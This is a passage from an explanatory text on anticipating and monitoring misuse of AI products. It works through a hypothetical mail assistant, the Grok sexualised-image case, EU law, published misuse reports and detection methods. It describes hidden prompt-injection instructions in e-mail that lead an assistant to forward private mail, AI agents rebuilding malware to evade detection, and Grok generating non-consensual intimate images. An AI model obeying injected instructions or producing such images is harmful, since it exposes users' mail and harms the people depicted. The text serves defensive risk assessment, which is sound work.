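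Suppose the mail company will accept one successful hidden instruction a month. With a threefold margin, its estimate must be no higher than one every 90 days. Strangers make about 2,000 attempts a day, or 180,000 in 90 days. To support that estimate by testing alone, the company would need about 540,000 trials with no successful attack, compared with 180,000 without the margin. Those trials would cover only the methods its testers had thought of.

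The argument is stronger if part of it rests on the design. If ordinary code withholds the sending tool whenever the assistant summarises mail, engineers can check that code directly, and the claim holds even for attacks nobody has invented yet. The company then needs trials only for cases where the model has both outside text and the sending tool.

A limited release can provide more evidence, though it is better at revealing common faults than rare attacks. NIST recommends release plans that yield real-world evidence without significant misuse risk, and asks developers to consider delaying or restricting a release when they cannot manage the risk. If the company gave the assistant to 1% of its users for a month, it would see about 600 wrong summaries, enough to study, but those users would also receive only about 600 hidden instructions. Even if none of these succeeded, the true success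 rate could be as high as 0.5%, which would mean ten successes a day after full release.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) give a worked argument of this kind in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. Their hypothetical developer has a red team measure how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, then uses a model of misusers' behaviour to estimate how much misuse that effort would deter. The developer repeats the measurement after release, so an argument that held at launch can later fail.

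Anthropic applied something like a margin of safety when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It turned on stricter safeguards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons because it could no longer rule out that the model was capable enough to need them, though it had not established this.

The person who approves the release should have the authority to delay it and should not be the manager whose bonus depends on it. For the mail assistant, that might be an executive responsible for customers' safety, with written opinions from the red team and the survivors' specialist attached to the approval. The approval should cover a named version, a stated level of risk and a limited period. It can't fully settle whether the risk is acceptable, because the company is accepting that risk on behalf of people who never agreed to it, such as the fraudster's victims.

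Certain changes should reopen the analysis automatically. A new model may refuse different requests or imitate the user better. A new tool, such as access to bank statements, makes new harms possible. A new audience matters too, as when a company offers an office product to schools. Teams most easily overlook a new way of reaching an existing function, because the function itself has not changed.

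### How Grok's image editing went wrong

xAI made that mistake with Grok, a chatbot built into the social network X, which belongs to the same group of companies. The fullest official account is the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which supplies the dates below.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
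| March 2025 | Users can ask the @Grok account on X to generate images, and about a month later to edit them |
| July 2025 | A new model, Grok Imagine, preserves people's faces better in edited pictures |
| 23–24 December 2025 | xAI adds an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's |
| 28 December | X and xAI begin investigating after public complaints |
| 8 January 2026 | xAI blocks sexualised edits of real people through @Grok and limits that account's image generation to paying users |
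| 14 January | xAI extends the block to Grok's other versions |

The button took users to Grok's own site, where they could change a photograph by typing a request, then download the result or post it on X. According to SpaceDaily, requests included "put her in a bikini" and "remove her clothes". Users could also ask @Grok in a public conversation, where its answers were public by default, and neither route gave the person in the photograph a say.

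The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's image posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that there were about 3 million sexualised images of men, women or children over 11 days. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the Center based its estimate on an AI-assisted analysis that classed 12,995 of 20,000 sampled images (65%) as sexualised, and applied that share to a total of 4.6 million.

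With a sample of that size, random error is under one percentage point, so the figure of 3 million depends mainly on what counts as sexualised and how well the software recognised it. The Center's estimate of 23,000 images of children is less certain because it corresponds to only about 100 images in the sample. Some of the images could show invented people or adults who had consented, so these totals are not counts of victims. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada took no position on the volume but concluded that such images were present. X had removed 126 posts after reports from Canadian users, and xAI had no reliable way to count the images made on its separate app and site.

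### What xAI had foreseen

xAI had thought of this misuse. Its privacy assessment of Grok mentioned photorealistic images made for sexual exploitation or blackmail. But xAI rated even the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk, given its existing safeguards, and never considered that large numbers of users might do it. One safeguard was to limit requests from people who had not logged in, on the theory that misusers would then need an account that xAI could ban. That might deter someone who wants to hide. It does little about a crowd of people who make such requests in public, under their own accounts.

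xAI saw no need to assess @Grok separately, because the account only offered "an alternative means of access" to existing services. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada disagreed, since an image that @Grok posts in a conversation reaches everyone who can read it. X, for its part, did not update its own assessment to cover Grok Imagine until March 2026, eight months after the model's release.

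X made a similar omission in its reports under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. Vergnolle (2026) points out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual reports. In one report, X recognised child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread a "low risk item".

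NIST had listed non-consensual intimate images and child abuse material among the misuses of AI models in January 2025, almost a year before the button appeared. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) describes a lawsuit, filed in November 2026, in which Virginia argues that most major developers had already designed their products to prevent sexualised images. Virginia also alleges that xAI chose weaker safeguards and instructed Grok to "assume good intent". No court has yet tested these claims.

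The main failures were therefore in ranking the misuse and choosing safeguards. A written misuse case might have helped, because its basic path would have included a stranger's photograph, one click and a public reply. Each step offered a capture point. xAI could have limited editing to a user's own pictures, refused to alter clothing on real people, or kept the results private. Limiting editing to a user's own pictures would have blocked many harmless edits, but the other two safeguards would have made little difference to most users. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada concluded that safeguards built in before launch could probably have prevented the harm, at comparable cost and with comparable benefits.

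### What changed, and what regulators did

The main technical block came 11 days after the companies began investigating. At the Center's estimated rate, Grok would have made about 270,000 sexualised images on each day of delay. A company that can switch off a new button within minutes can stop much of the harm before improving its filters.

The restriction to paying users did not stop subscribers from misusing Grok, and Virginia argues in its lawsuit that it "simply made that generation profitable". xAI told the Canadian investigators that it had extended its block to the standalone app on 14 January, but Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted reports that the app was still undressing people in photographs. In March, X reported that violations had fallen by about half but did not give the starting number. In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes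 of celebrities and an American politician still available on Grok's site, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans. The UK regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of £18 million or 10% of X's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). The European Commission opened an investigation in January that was still open in early December. Virginia and Oregon sued on the same day, and Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer-protection law.

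In June, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that X and xAI had broken Canadian privacy law. The companies had argued that users bear primary responsibility for what they generate. The Office replied that the companies had built and hosted the tool, and offered it commercially. It recommended suspending Grok Imagine until they could show that their safeguards worked. The companies refused, but agreed to annual outside audits, regular monitoring and a formal process for anticipating such problems. They had also improved their detection of requests to remove clothing, though the Office considered the effectiveness of these measures unproven.

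The companies maintain that such images have no place on their services. The AI business, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, told the Associated Press that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. In July, it also sued an American state over a law against non-consensual nude images, citing free speech (Rochefort, 2026, *xAI attaque en justice l'État*).

### Foreseeable misuse in EU law

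Article 3(13) of the EU's AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as using a system in a way that does not fit its intended purpose, but that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The definition does not require bad intent, so it covers people who trust a system too much as well as criminals.

Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to evaluate the risks of such misuse, adopt measures against them, and judge the remaining risk acceptable. High-risk systems include many of those used in recruitment, credit and education, and safety components of regulated products. A general mail assistant would probably fall outside these categories. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones the providers' duties until December 2027 for high-risk uses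 listed in the Act and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary and applies to companies that develop models. Its safety chapter covers only the most capable models. Developers who sign it agree to decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, to include a safety margin, and to report their reasoning to the EU's AI Office. They must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. The mail company could ask its supplier for whatever the supplier has published under the code, but would still have to do its own assessment of the subscriber and the partner.

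The ban on "nudification" systems applies more widely, because it doesn't depend on the high-risk categories. Since 2 December 2026, providers may not offer AI systems in the EU that are meant for making non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban can also cover a system with an innocent purpose. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) explains that, for child abuse material, the ban applies if such output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" without significant technical modification and the system lacks adequate safeguards. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards. People who deliberately use a system to make the material also break the law.

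Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services. Vergnolle doubts that new prohibitions are the best answer while the Commission has yet to enforce the Digital Services Act against X. However, that act covers online platforms and search engines, so it can apply to Grok through X but may not apply to a separate nudification app, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain*.

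### Whether "foreseeable" is a usable test

Foreseeability is a poor test for release because it excludes too few cases. A reasonable team could predict the human behaviour behind all four of the mail assistant's main cases, including the tenant who reads only the summary. The same is true of most of the other 20 cases on the list, since the team did predict them. Foreseeability can help a team choose which cases to assess, but not decide how much risk is too much. xAI foresaw the misuse of Grok and still made the wrong decision, because it misjudged how many people would take part.

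The wording of the nudification ban is more useful because a team can test whether a forbidden result is "reproducible". Testers with ordinary accounts and no technical skill try to get that result, and the team counts how often they succeed. Before testing for child abuse material, the company needs legal advice, because generating it is a crime. INHOPE mentions a limited defence under national law that can cover authorised testing.

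A team would still have to decide what rate counts as reproducible. A result that appears once in 1,000 attempts may seem like a fluke to a tester, but it would appear about 4,600 times at the volume Grok reached, 4.6 million images in 11 days. A sensible limit would be based on the expected number of victims. "Adequate" safeguards are equally open to interpretation. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on how the bans apply, with comments open until 8 January 2027.

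Leaving a misuse case off the written list offers a company little legal protection, because the legal question is what it could reasonably have foreseen, whether or not anyone wrote it down. Lawyers may still worry that the list will be used to prove the company foresaw the harm, and the Canadian investigators did use xAI's own assessment against it. But they also criticised xAI for having no separate assessment of @Grok, and Vergnolle criticises X for reports that never mentioned Grok. A company with a dated list, a reason for each rating and test results for its safeguards can at least argue that its decision was reasonable when it made it.

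## Finding misuse that nobody listed

The mail company proceeded with its list of 24 misuse cases, noting that about six more were probably missing. It can never complete the list, because the assistant runs on a general-purpose model and people keep finding new uses for it. The company therefore has to look for unpredicted misuse after release.

### Why the list stays open

A cash machine has perhaps a dozen functions, and an analyst can ask how somebody might abuse each one. The mail assistant has only a few tools, but its main function is to answer any request a user can type. NIST points out that people can use a general-purpose model in domains and systems that its developer never considered.

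The model's capabilities are also hard to predict. More training data, more computing power or a larger model often improves performance, but NIST describes these as imprecise guides to what a particular model will be able to do. A good test result on one task may be a poor guide to performance on another that looks similar. When the mail company's supplier delivers a new model, the team cannot tell from the announcement which misuse has become easier.

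Misusers also combine a model with other tools. Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) describes accounts that used ChatGPT alongside social media and other tools while posing as a dating agency, law firms and US officials. One group, probably based in China, wrote e-mails inviting American officials and policy analysts to paid consultations and asked for guidance on face-swapping software. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that misusers increasingly appear to use several AI models. One influence operation, probably Russian, had ChatGPT write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models.

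There are soon more combinations than a team could list. If the assistant has 5 functions and a misuser can choose from 20 outside tools, there are 100 ways to pair a function with a tool and 950 ways to combine one with two tools. Most of these are useless or harmless, but nobody can check them all. The risk can also change without any change to the assistant. For example, if a large bank stopped phoning customers about unusual payments, the subscriber's fraud would immediately become easier.

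### What forecasters expected

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) is one of the best-known attempts to predict misuse. Its 26 authors considered technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years, and described scenarios for digital, physical and political security. They expected AI to let more people carry out familiar attacks, more often and against more targets. They wrote that people would "undoubtedly" invent malicious uses the authors had not foreseen, and did not present their scenarios as definitive forecasts.

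A year later, in February 2019, similar fears led OpenAI to release only a small version of its new language model, GPT-2. It worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. That report doesn't prove the fears were groundless, because GPT-2 was weak by later standards and OpenAI had no way to track what people did with copies on their own computers.

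OpenAI could see more of how people used GPT-3, because the model ran on its own servers. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that OpenAI had prepared mainly for misleading political content, and for malware written with Codex, its programming model. In the first two years, it found and stopped hundreds of actors who were misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had not anticipated some of this misuse, and had expected other kinds to be less common.

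The mistaken forecast had also led to a poor safeguard. Earlier influence operations had relied on people writing long misleading articles, so OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's answers. A pilot study then found that these limits had little effect on policy violations, which meant customers had put up with shorter answers for little benefit. OpenAI came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading content might be the greater risk.

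The post gives no figures for individual kinds of misuse, so readers cannot tell how far off the forecast was. It is still unusually frank, and it describes a kind of mistake a company can find only by checking its old predictions.

### What people did

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) collects 191 cases from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. The researchers found them using software that searches millions of sources, including social media, and a manual search of news sites and blogs. In nearly nine in ten cases, people exploited what a system could already do, usually with little technical skill. The most common tactic was impersonating a real person. Apart from research demonstrations, the paper reports only two attacks on AI systems themselves.

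| Goal | Share |
|---|---|
| Influencing opinion | 27% |
| Making money from products or services | 21% |
| Scams and fraud | 18% |
| Research demonstrations | 15% |
| Harassment | 6% |
| Cyber-attacks | 1% |

These shares count tactics, so a case that used three tactics counts three times. The study also leaves out accidents, so it doesn't cover cases like the tenant's.

Some of the misuse broke no rules. Consultants for a Philadelphia sheriff invented favourable news stories for her campaign website, and sellers filled online shops with low-quality books. Marchal and colleagues argue that such uses, even when they are not overtly malicious and do not violate a tool's terms, can do significant harm by making it harder to tell what is genuine. A company that looks only for violations of its terms will miss these uses.

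AI companies' reports describe more technical misuse. In January 2025, Google found that state-backed groups were using its Gemini models mainly to work faster. By November it was describing malware that queried a language model while running. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that AI directly carried out or coordinated most of the cyber operations it describes, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the AI had stolen.

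### Foreseen, underrated and missed

Several of the scenarios that Brundage and colleagues described in 2018 came true in some detail. They suggested that an attacker might no longer need to speak the target's language. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers using ChatGPT to write messages that sound less obviously non-native. They also warned that attackers could use AI to produce variants of malicious code and find the one that best evaded security tools. Eight years later, Anthropic found suspected Russian spies whose AI agents kept rebuilding any malware that a security product had detected until it went undetected.

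Another scenario from 2018 was copying a company's model by sending it many inputs and studying the outputs. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic has accused Chinese AI firms of trying to replicate Claude's capabilities.

Sexual deepfakes were already spreading in 2018. Brundage and colleagues discussed them in a paragraph about media platforms, as an early sign that people might stop trusting video, but did not include them in their scenarios. Marchal and colleagues later counted 22 cases involving non-consensual intimate images, half of them for profit. Grok then produced such images on a far larger scale.

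| Misuse | What the forecast contained | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent messages in a language the sender writes poorly | Described in 2018 | Foreseen |
| Malware that AI rebuilds until it evades detection | Described in 2018 | Foreseen |
| Copying a model through its answers | Listed in 2018 | Foreseen |
| Sexual deepfakes | Mentioned in 2018, but not as a scenario | Underrated |
| Promotion of dubious medical products | Less prominent than influence operations in OpenAI's assessments | Underrated |
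| Videos that give voices to dead or missing children | Absent from the 2018 scenarios | Missed |
| Cloned voices of actors reading out the actors' own addresses | Absent from the 2018 scenarios | Missed |

The verdicts depend on how broadly one reads a forecast. Brundage and colleagues expected software to imitate voices and criminals to use it for impersonation, so a generous reader could move the last two rows to "foreseen". But they did not predict that people would imitate a dead child to "raise awareness", or that the victims would include grieving families.

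The mail company should expect similar surprises. It knows that the assistant can imitate a user's style, but it doesn't know everyone who might want it to. It should therefore write specific misuse cases. If it lists only "impersonation", almost any later incident will seem to have been anticipated, and nobody will learn what the team overlooked.

### What the reports leave out

Journalists and AI companies see different kinds of misuse. Cyber-attacks account for only 3 of the 249 entries in Marchal and colleagues' count of tactics from media reports, yet Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber-related violations in the year to March 2026. Cyber misuse probably grew between the two periods. It is also less likely to be reported, because the victim of a hack seldom knows that the attacker used AI, whereas a fake video of a politician makes news at once. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge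 that the media favour sensational cases.

Companies' reports are selective too. Anthropic describes its cases as the "most notable and novel", not as typical, so readers cannot use them to estimate how common any kind of misuse is. Stiefel, in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, welcomes Anthropic's report for replacing hypothetical dangers with evidence, and is encouraged that the company detected and disrupted the attempts. But the report, like the data on banned accounts, covers only misuse that Anthropic found.

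Outsiders can find misuse that a company has missed. OODA Loop describes AkiraBot, a program that used an OpenAI model to write unique advertising messages for small businesses' websites. The activity continued for four months before the security firm SentinelOne told OpenAI, which then closed the account. Companies also decide whom to tell about misuse. According to The Decoder, OpenAI suspended accounts that had asked for poison and bioweapon recipes but did not report the incidents to the authorities, and the law did not require it to.

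Even a reassuring statistic depends on what the company can detect. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than others use it to carry them out. SiliconANGLE (2025) repeated this estimate without "up to". If OpenAI recognised only half of the scammers' use, a measured ratio of three to one would mean a true ratio of 1.5 to one. Scammers also try to hide, unlike worried people who paste in a suspicious message.

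These sources barely cover abuse by partners. It is not among the seven areas in Anthropic's report, which are cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and copying of models. The surveillance mentioned in the report's introduction targets dissidents. OpenAI (2025) also leaves abuse by partners out of its examples of what it works to prevent, such as child exploitation, scams and spam. LITMUS also misses harms that nobody has recorded. If the mail company updated its list only from published reports, it would learn far more about spies than about the partner.

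### Capabilities, earlier models and staged release

Developers can track a short list of capabilities instead of trying to list every possible use. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does this for catastrophic dangers, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, or improving itself and escaping human control (Fortune, 2025). A developer that finds a model is good at hacking can add safeguards without having to guess who will attack what.

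This works best when the capability is rare and dangerous in itself. Most of the mail assistant's misuse relies on capabilities the company wants, such as writing fluently and finding things quickly. Marchal and colleagues make the same point about realistic images, which developers are working hard to improve. AkiraBot used a small, cheap model. Developers can also track the wrong capabilities. In the same 2025 revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and chose to handle it through its rules for users.

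Companies can also learn from earlier models, which NIST calls proxy models. NIST wants developers to compare those models' test results with how people actually used them, to see whether a test predicts real misuse. But misusers change their methods faster than the records are updated. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored group running largely autonomous attacks. By September 2026, it had found the same method among every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals.

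The records also cover the newest models least. Apart from one case of illicit copying, all the misuse in Anthropic's report involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, not the more capable Fable and Mythos. Anthropic credits Mythos's safeguards with greatly reducing its ability to do harmful cyber work. That may be right, but misusers have also had less time to learn to use these models.

Widening access in stages gives a company time to learn before a mistake affects everyone. OpenAI first released GPT-3 in a private test with few users, studied new uses in small pilots and later opened it to more people. NIST suggests offering a model as a service before letting anyone download it, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. It also suggests giving access first to people who can fix weaknesses, such as cybersecurity professionals.

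A limited release reveals little about rare misusers or rare attacks. If the mail company gave the assistant to 20,000 of its 2 million users, chosen at random, it would expect to include only 0.8 of the estimated 80 fraudsters, with about a 45% chance of including none. A month without detected misuse would therefore be weak evidence that a full release would be safe. Volunteers might be less representative than a random sample, and fraudsters who know that the company is watching closely may wait. Delaying the full release also protects less when others can build something similar. In August 2019, two researchers released a copy of the full GPT-2 model that they had trained themselves, about three months before OpenAI released the original.

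### The cost of false alarms

The remaining approach is to monitor how people use the product, with the automatic scans and human review that NIST suggests. This is harder than it looks because misuse is so rare.

The mail company's 80 fraudsters send about 1,300 messages a day. They also ask for new drafts and help with replies, so suppose they make 2,000 requests a day in total, or 25 each. The other 19,998,000 daily requests are honest. A detector that examines every request catches 95% of the fraudulent ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the honest ones.

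- Correct alarms: 95% of 2,000 is 1,900.
- False alarms: 0.5% of 19,998,000 is about 100,000.
- Share of alarms that are correct: 1,900 ÷ 101,900, or about 1.9%.

More than 98 of every 100 flagged requests would be honest. Spending one minute on each flagged request would take reviewers about 1,700 hours a day, and they would read the private mail of many innocent people. Catching all of the fraud instead of 95% would hardly help, because it would add only 100 correct alarms. For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector would have to make about 50 times fewer false alarms, flagging only about 1 honest request in 10,500.

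Grouping the alarms by account helps much more. Each fraudster makes 25 requests a day and would receive about 24 flags. Honest users make 10 each, and 95% of them would receive none. If the company reviews only accounts with at least three flags in a day, and the detector's mistakes are random, an honest user has about a 1 in 70,000 chance of being reviewed. That gives about 29 accounts among 2 million.

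| What reviewers see each day | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flagged request | 1,900 | 100,000 | 1.9% |
| Accounts with three flags, if mistakes are random | 80 | 29 | 73% |
| Accounts with three flags, if 2,000 honest businesses resemble fraudsters | 80 | 1,260 | 6% |

The last row is more realistic because the detector's mistakes are not random. A small business that chases late payments all day will trigger it again and again. If there are 2,000 such businesses and the detector flags 30% of their requests, about 1,230 of them will reach three flags on any given day. The share of correct alarms falls to 6%, but the company has only about 1,340 accounts to review instead of 102,000 requests. Many will be the same businesses as the day before, so a reviewer can clear each one once and check it again only if its behaviour changes.

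Fraudsters can adapt to this as well. One who spread 25 requests over 25 accounts would never reach three flags on any one account, so the company would have to link them through payment details or similar messages. A criminal may also use somebody else's account. Anthropic reports that attackers stole a company's API key, the credential its software used to reach an AI model, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

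Grouping requests by account does not help find misuse by the partner, who may make only one request a week, from the user's own account. The partner's question about last month's journeys looks just like one the user would ask when filling in an expenses form.

### Finding patterns without reading the mail

A fraud detector looks for fraud, so it cannot find a kind of misuse that nobody has thought of. To find that, analysts need an overview of what people are doing, preferably without reading their conversations. Anthropic described a system for this, called Clio, in December 2024. It works in four steps:

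1. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out names and other private details.
2. Clio converts the summaries into embeddings, as Farsight does with prompts, and groups similar ones.
3. A language model gives each group a title and a description, again without private details.
4. Clio removes groups that contain too few users or conversations, and arranges the rest in a hierarchy for analysts to browse.

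Clio doesn't need anyone to name the categories beforehand. In one case, it revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search results. No single conversation had broken Anthropic's rules, but the similar prompts across accounts showed that somebody was coordinating them. Clio also helped reveal that other detectors had wrongly flagged conversations about combat in the game Dungeons & Dragons. In a test on about 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, it recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

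Anthropic later developed a related method for models that operate a computer. It summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries. This can expose a click farm, which generates fake ad clicks, because each click looks ordinary and only the repetition reveals the operation.

Suppose the mail company builds something similar and finds a group of 300 accounts whose owners are sorting applications for rented flats. Most want to know who can move in soonest, but according to the group's description, some ask the assistant to decline applicants with foreign-sounding names. Nobody had listed this case. These landlords have paid for their accounts, read only their own mail and send polite refusals, but they harm the applicants they reject, who will never know why they lost the flat.

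Removing small groups protects privacy but also hides rare misuse. If the company removed groups of fewer than 100 accounts, its 80 fraudsters could not form their own group and would be hidden among honest businesses sending payment reminders. A lower minimum would reveal more but make it easier to identify someone from a description. The partner would stay hidden at any minimum, because the harm depends on who is making the request. A summary can also omit the detail that reveals misuse. For example, the model might have described the landlords' requests only as "managing housing applications".

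Privacy is a more serious problem for the mail company than for a chatbot provider, because the requests draw on letters from people who never agreed to the assistant's terms. Even an automatic summary uses their mail. The company should tell its customers about the analysis, delete the summaries soon afterwards, and require separate permission before anyone traces a group back to named accounts.

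### Following an attack through the system

Summaries of conversations would not help much in finding hidden instructions. When a user asks for a summary of the day's mail, the request is harmless, and the attack takes place between a stranger's message in that mail and the assistant's tools. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies should expect such attacks during normal operation and record what happens at every stage. Security teams already monitor ordinary computers this way, but conventional faults tend to have clear symptoms, whereas a misled model may produce a plausible answer.

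Their framework divides an application's work into eight stages, from the user's request to the final answer, and covers 14 categories of threat. For each kind of attack, it specifies what to record and why. Applied to the mail assistant, the records might include:

- which messages the software put into the prompt, who sent them and when;
- whether material that should be plain data contains commands;
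- where in the prompt the outside text appeared, since a model is more likely to follow an instruction near the end;
- which tools the assistant then used, and what left the mailbox.

A command in an e-mail proves little by itself, because many honest e-mails contain commands such as "please send me the report". But if a stranger's message contains a command, and the assistant forwards private mail to that stranger a second later, the sequence is highly suspicious. Once one victim complains, an investigator could also search old records for the same sequence.

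The framework is still a list of known threats. One of its 14 categories is misuse of the application, and the signs include high-risk requests, repeated attempts to get around a refusal, and tools with more power than they need. The fraudulent subscriber and the landlords might show none of these signs. Zhang and colleagues also suggest measuring how far a request lies from normal ones, which does not require a list. This could reveal a strange new attack, but it might miss requests about unpaid invoices and housing applications because they are normal.

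Detailed records create their own risk. The company decided to keep no history of requests because a partner might read it. A security log would contain much of the same information, so neither users nor anyone using their accounts should have access to it. The company should also restrict staff access and delete entries after a fixed period, perhaps 30 days. However, an investigation that started after four months, as with AkiraBot, would then find nothing.

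### Returning a finding to the list

When analysts notice landlords using the feature to sort applicants, they should write this up as a misuse case, naming the applicants as the people harmed, so that the team can rank and test it like the others. They should also look for similar cases, such as employers who sort job applicants in the same way.

The team should then ask why it missed the case. It might have found the case by starting from the harm and asking who could lose a home for a reason other than a wrong date. Perhaps nobody at the meetings had worked on housing or discrimination. If so, the team should invite someone who has, because that person may know of other cases that monitoring would not reveal.

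People outside the company will find some of the misuse, as happened with AkiraBot. NIST recommends protecting and rewarding people who report problems, and promising not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith. It also recommends deciding beforehand who will respond to an incident, practising for urgent ones, and sharing verified reports with other developers and incident databases. Another mail company could then check for the landlords' case before its own customers are harmed.

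NIST also suggests that developers record how their past risk assessments compare with what actually happened with similar models. OpenAI's 2022 post is a published comparison of this kind, though without numbers. A product team can be more precise, provided that it wrote its predictions down. After three months, the mail company's comparison might look like this:

| Case | Prediction | Found | Possible reason for the difference |
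|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | 1 success a day | 1 every four days | Safeguards worked, or users did not notice |
| Fraud by a subscriber | 80 fraudsters | 48 fraudsters | Less fraud, or weak detection |
| Wrong summaries | 2,000 a day | 3,500 a day, estimated from a sample | Real letters were messier than the test letters |
| Landlords rejecting applicants by name | None | 40 accounts | Nobody thought of it |

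The fraud figure includes only the fraudsters that somebody found, so it may make the company's prediction look too pessimistic. NIST recommends testing detection systems by red-teaming, and the results can help correct the count. Suppose testers open 20 accounts and behave like the fraudster in the misuse case, and the company detects 12 of them, or 60%. If it detects real fraudsters at the same rate, the 48 it found imply a total of 48 ÷ 0.6 = 80, which matches the prediction.

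With only 20 test accounts, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, which puts the number of fraudsters between about 60 and 130. Real fraudsters may also hide better than the testers did, which would make the number higher. The company should record this range along with the 48 fraudsters it found. Someone who saw only that 80 were expected and 48 were found would probably lower the estimate for the next release, and might also relax the safeguards.
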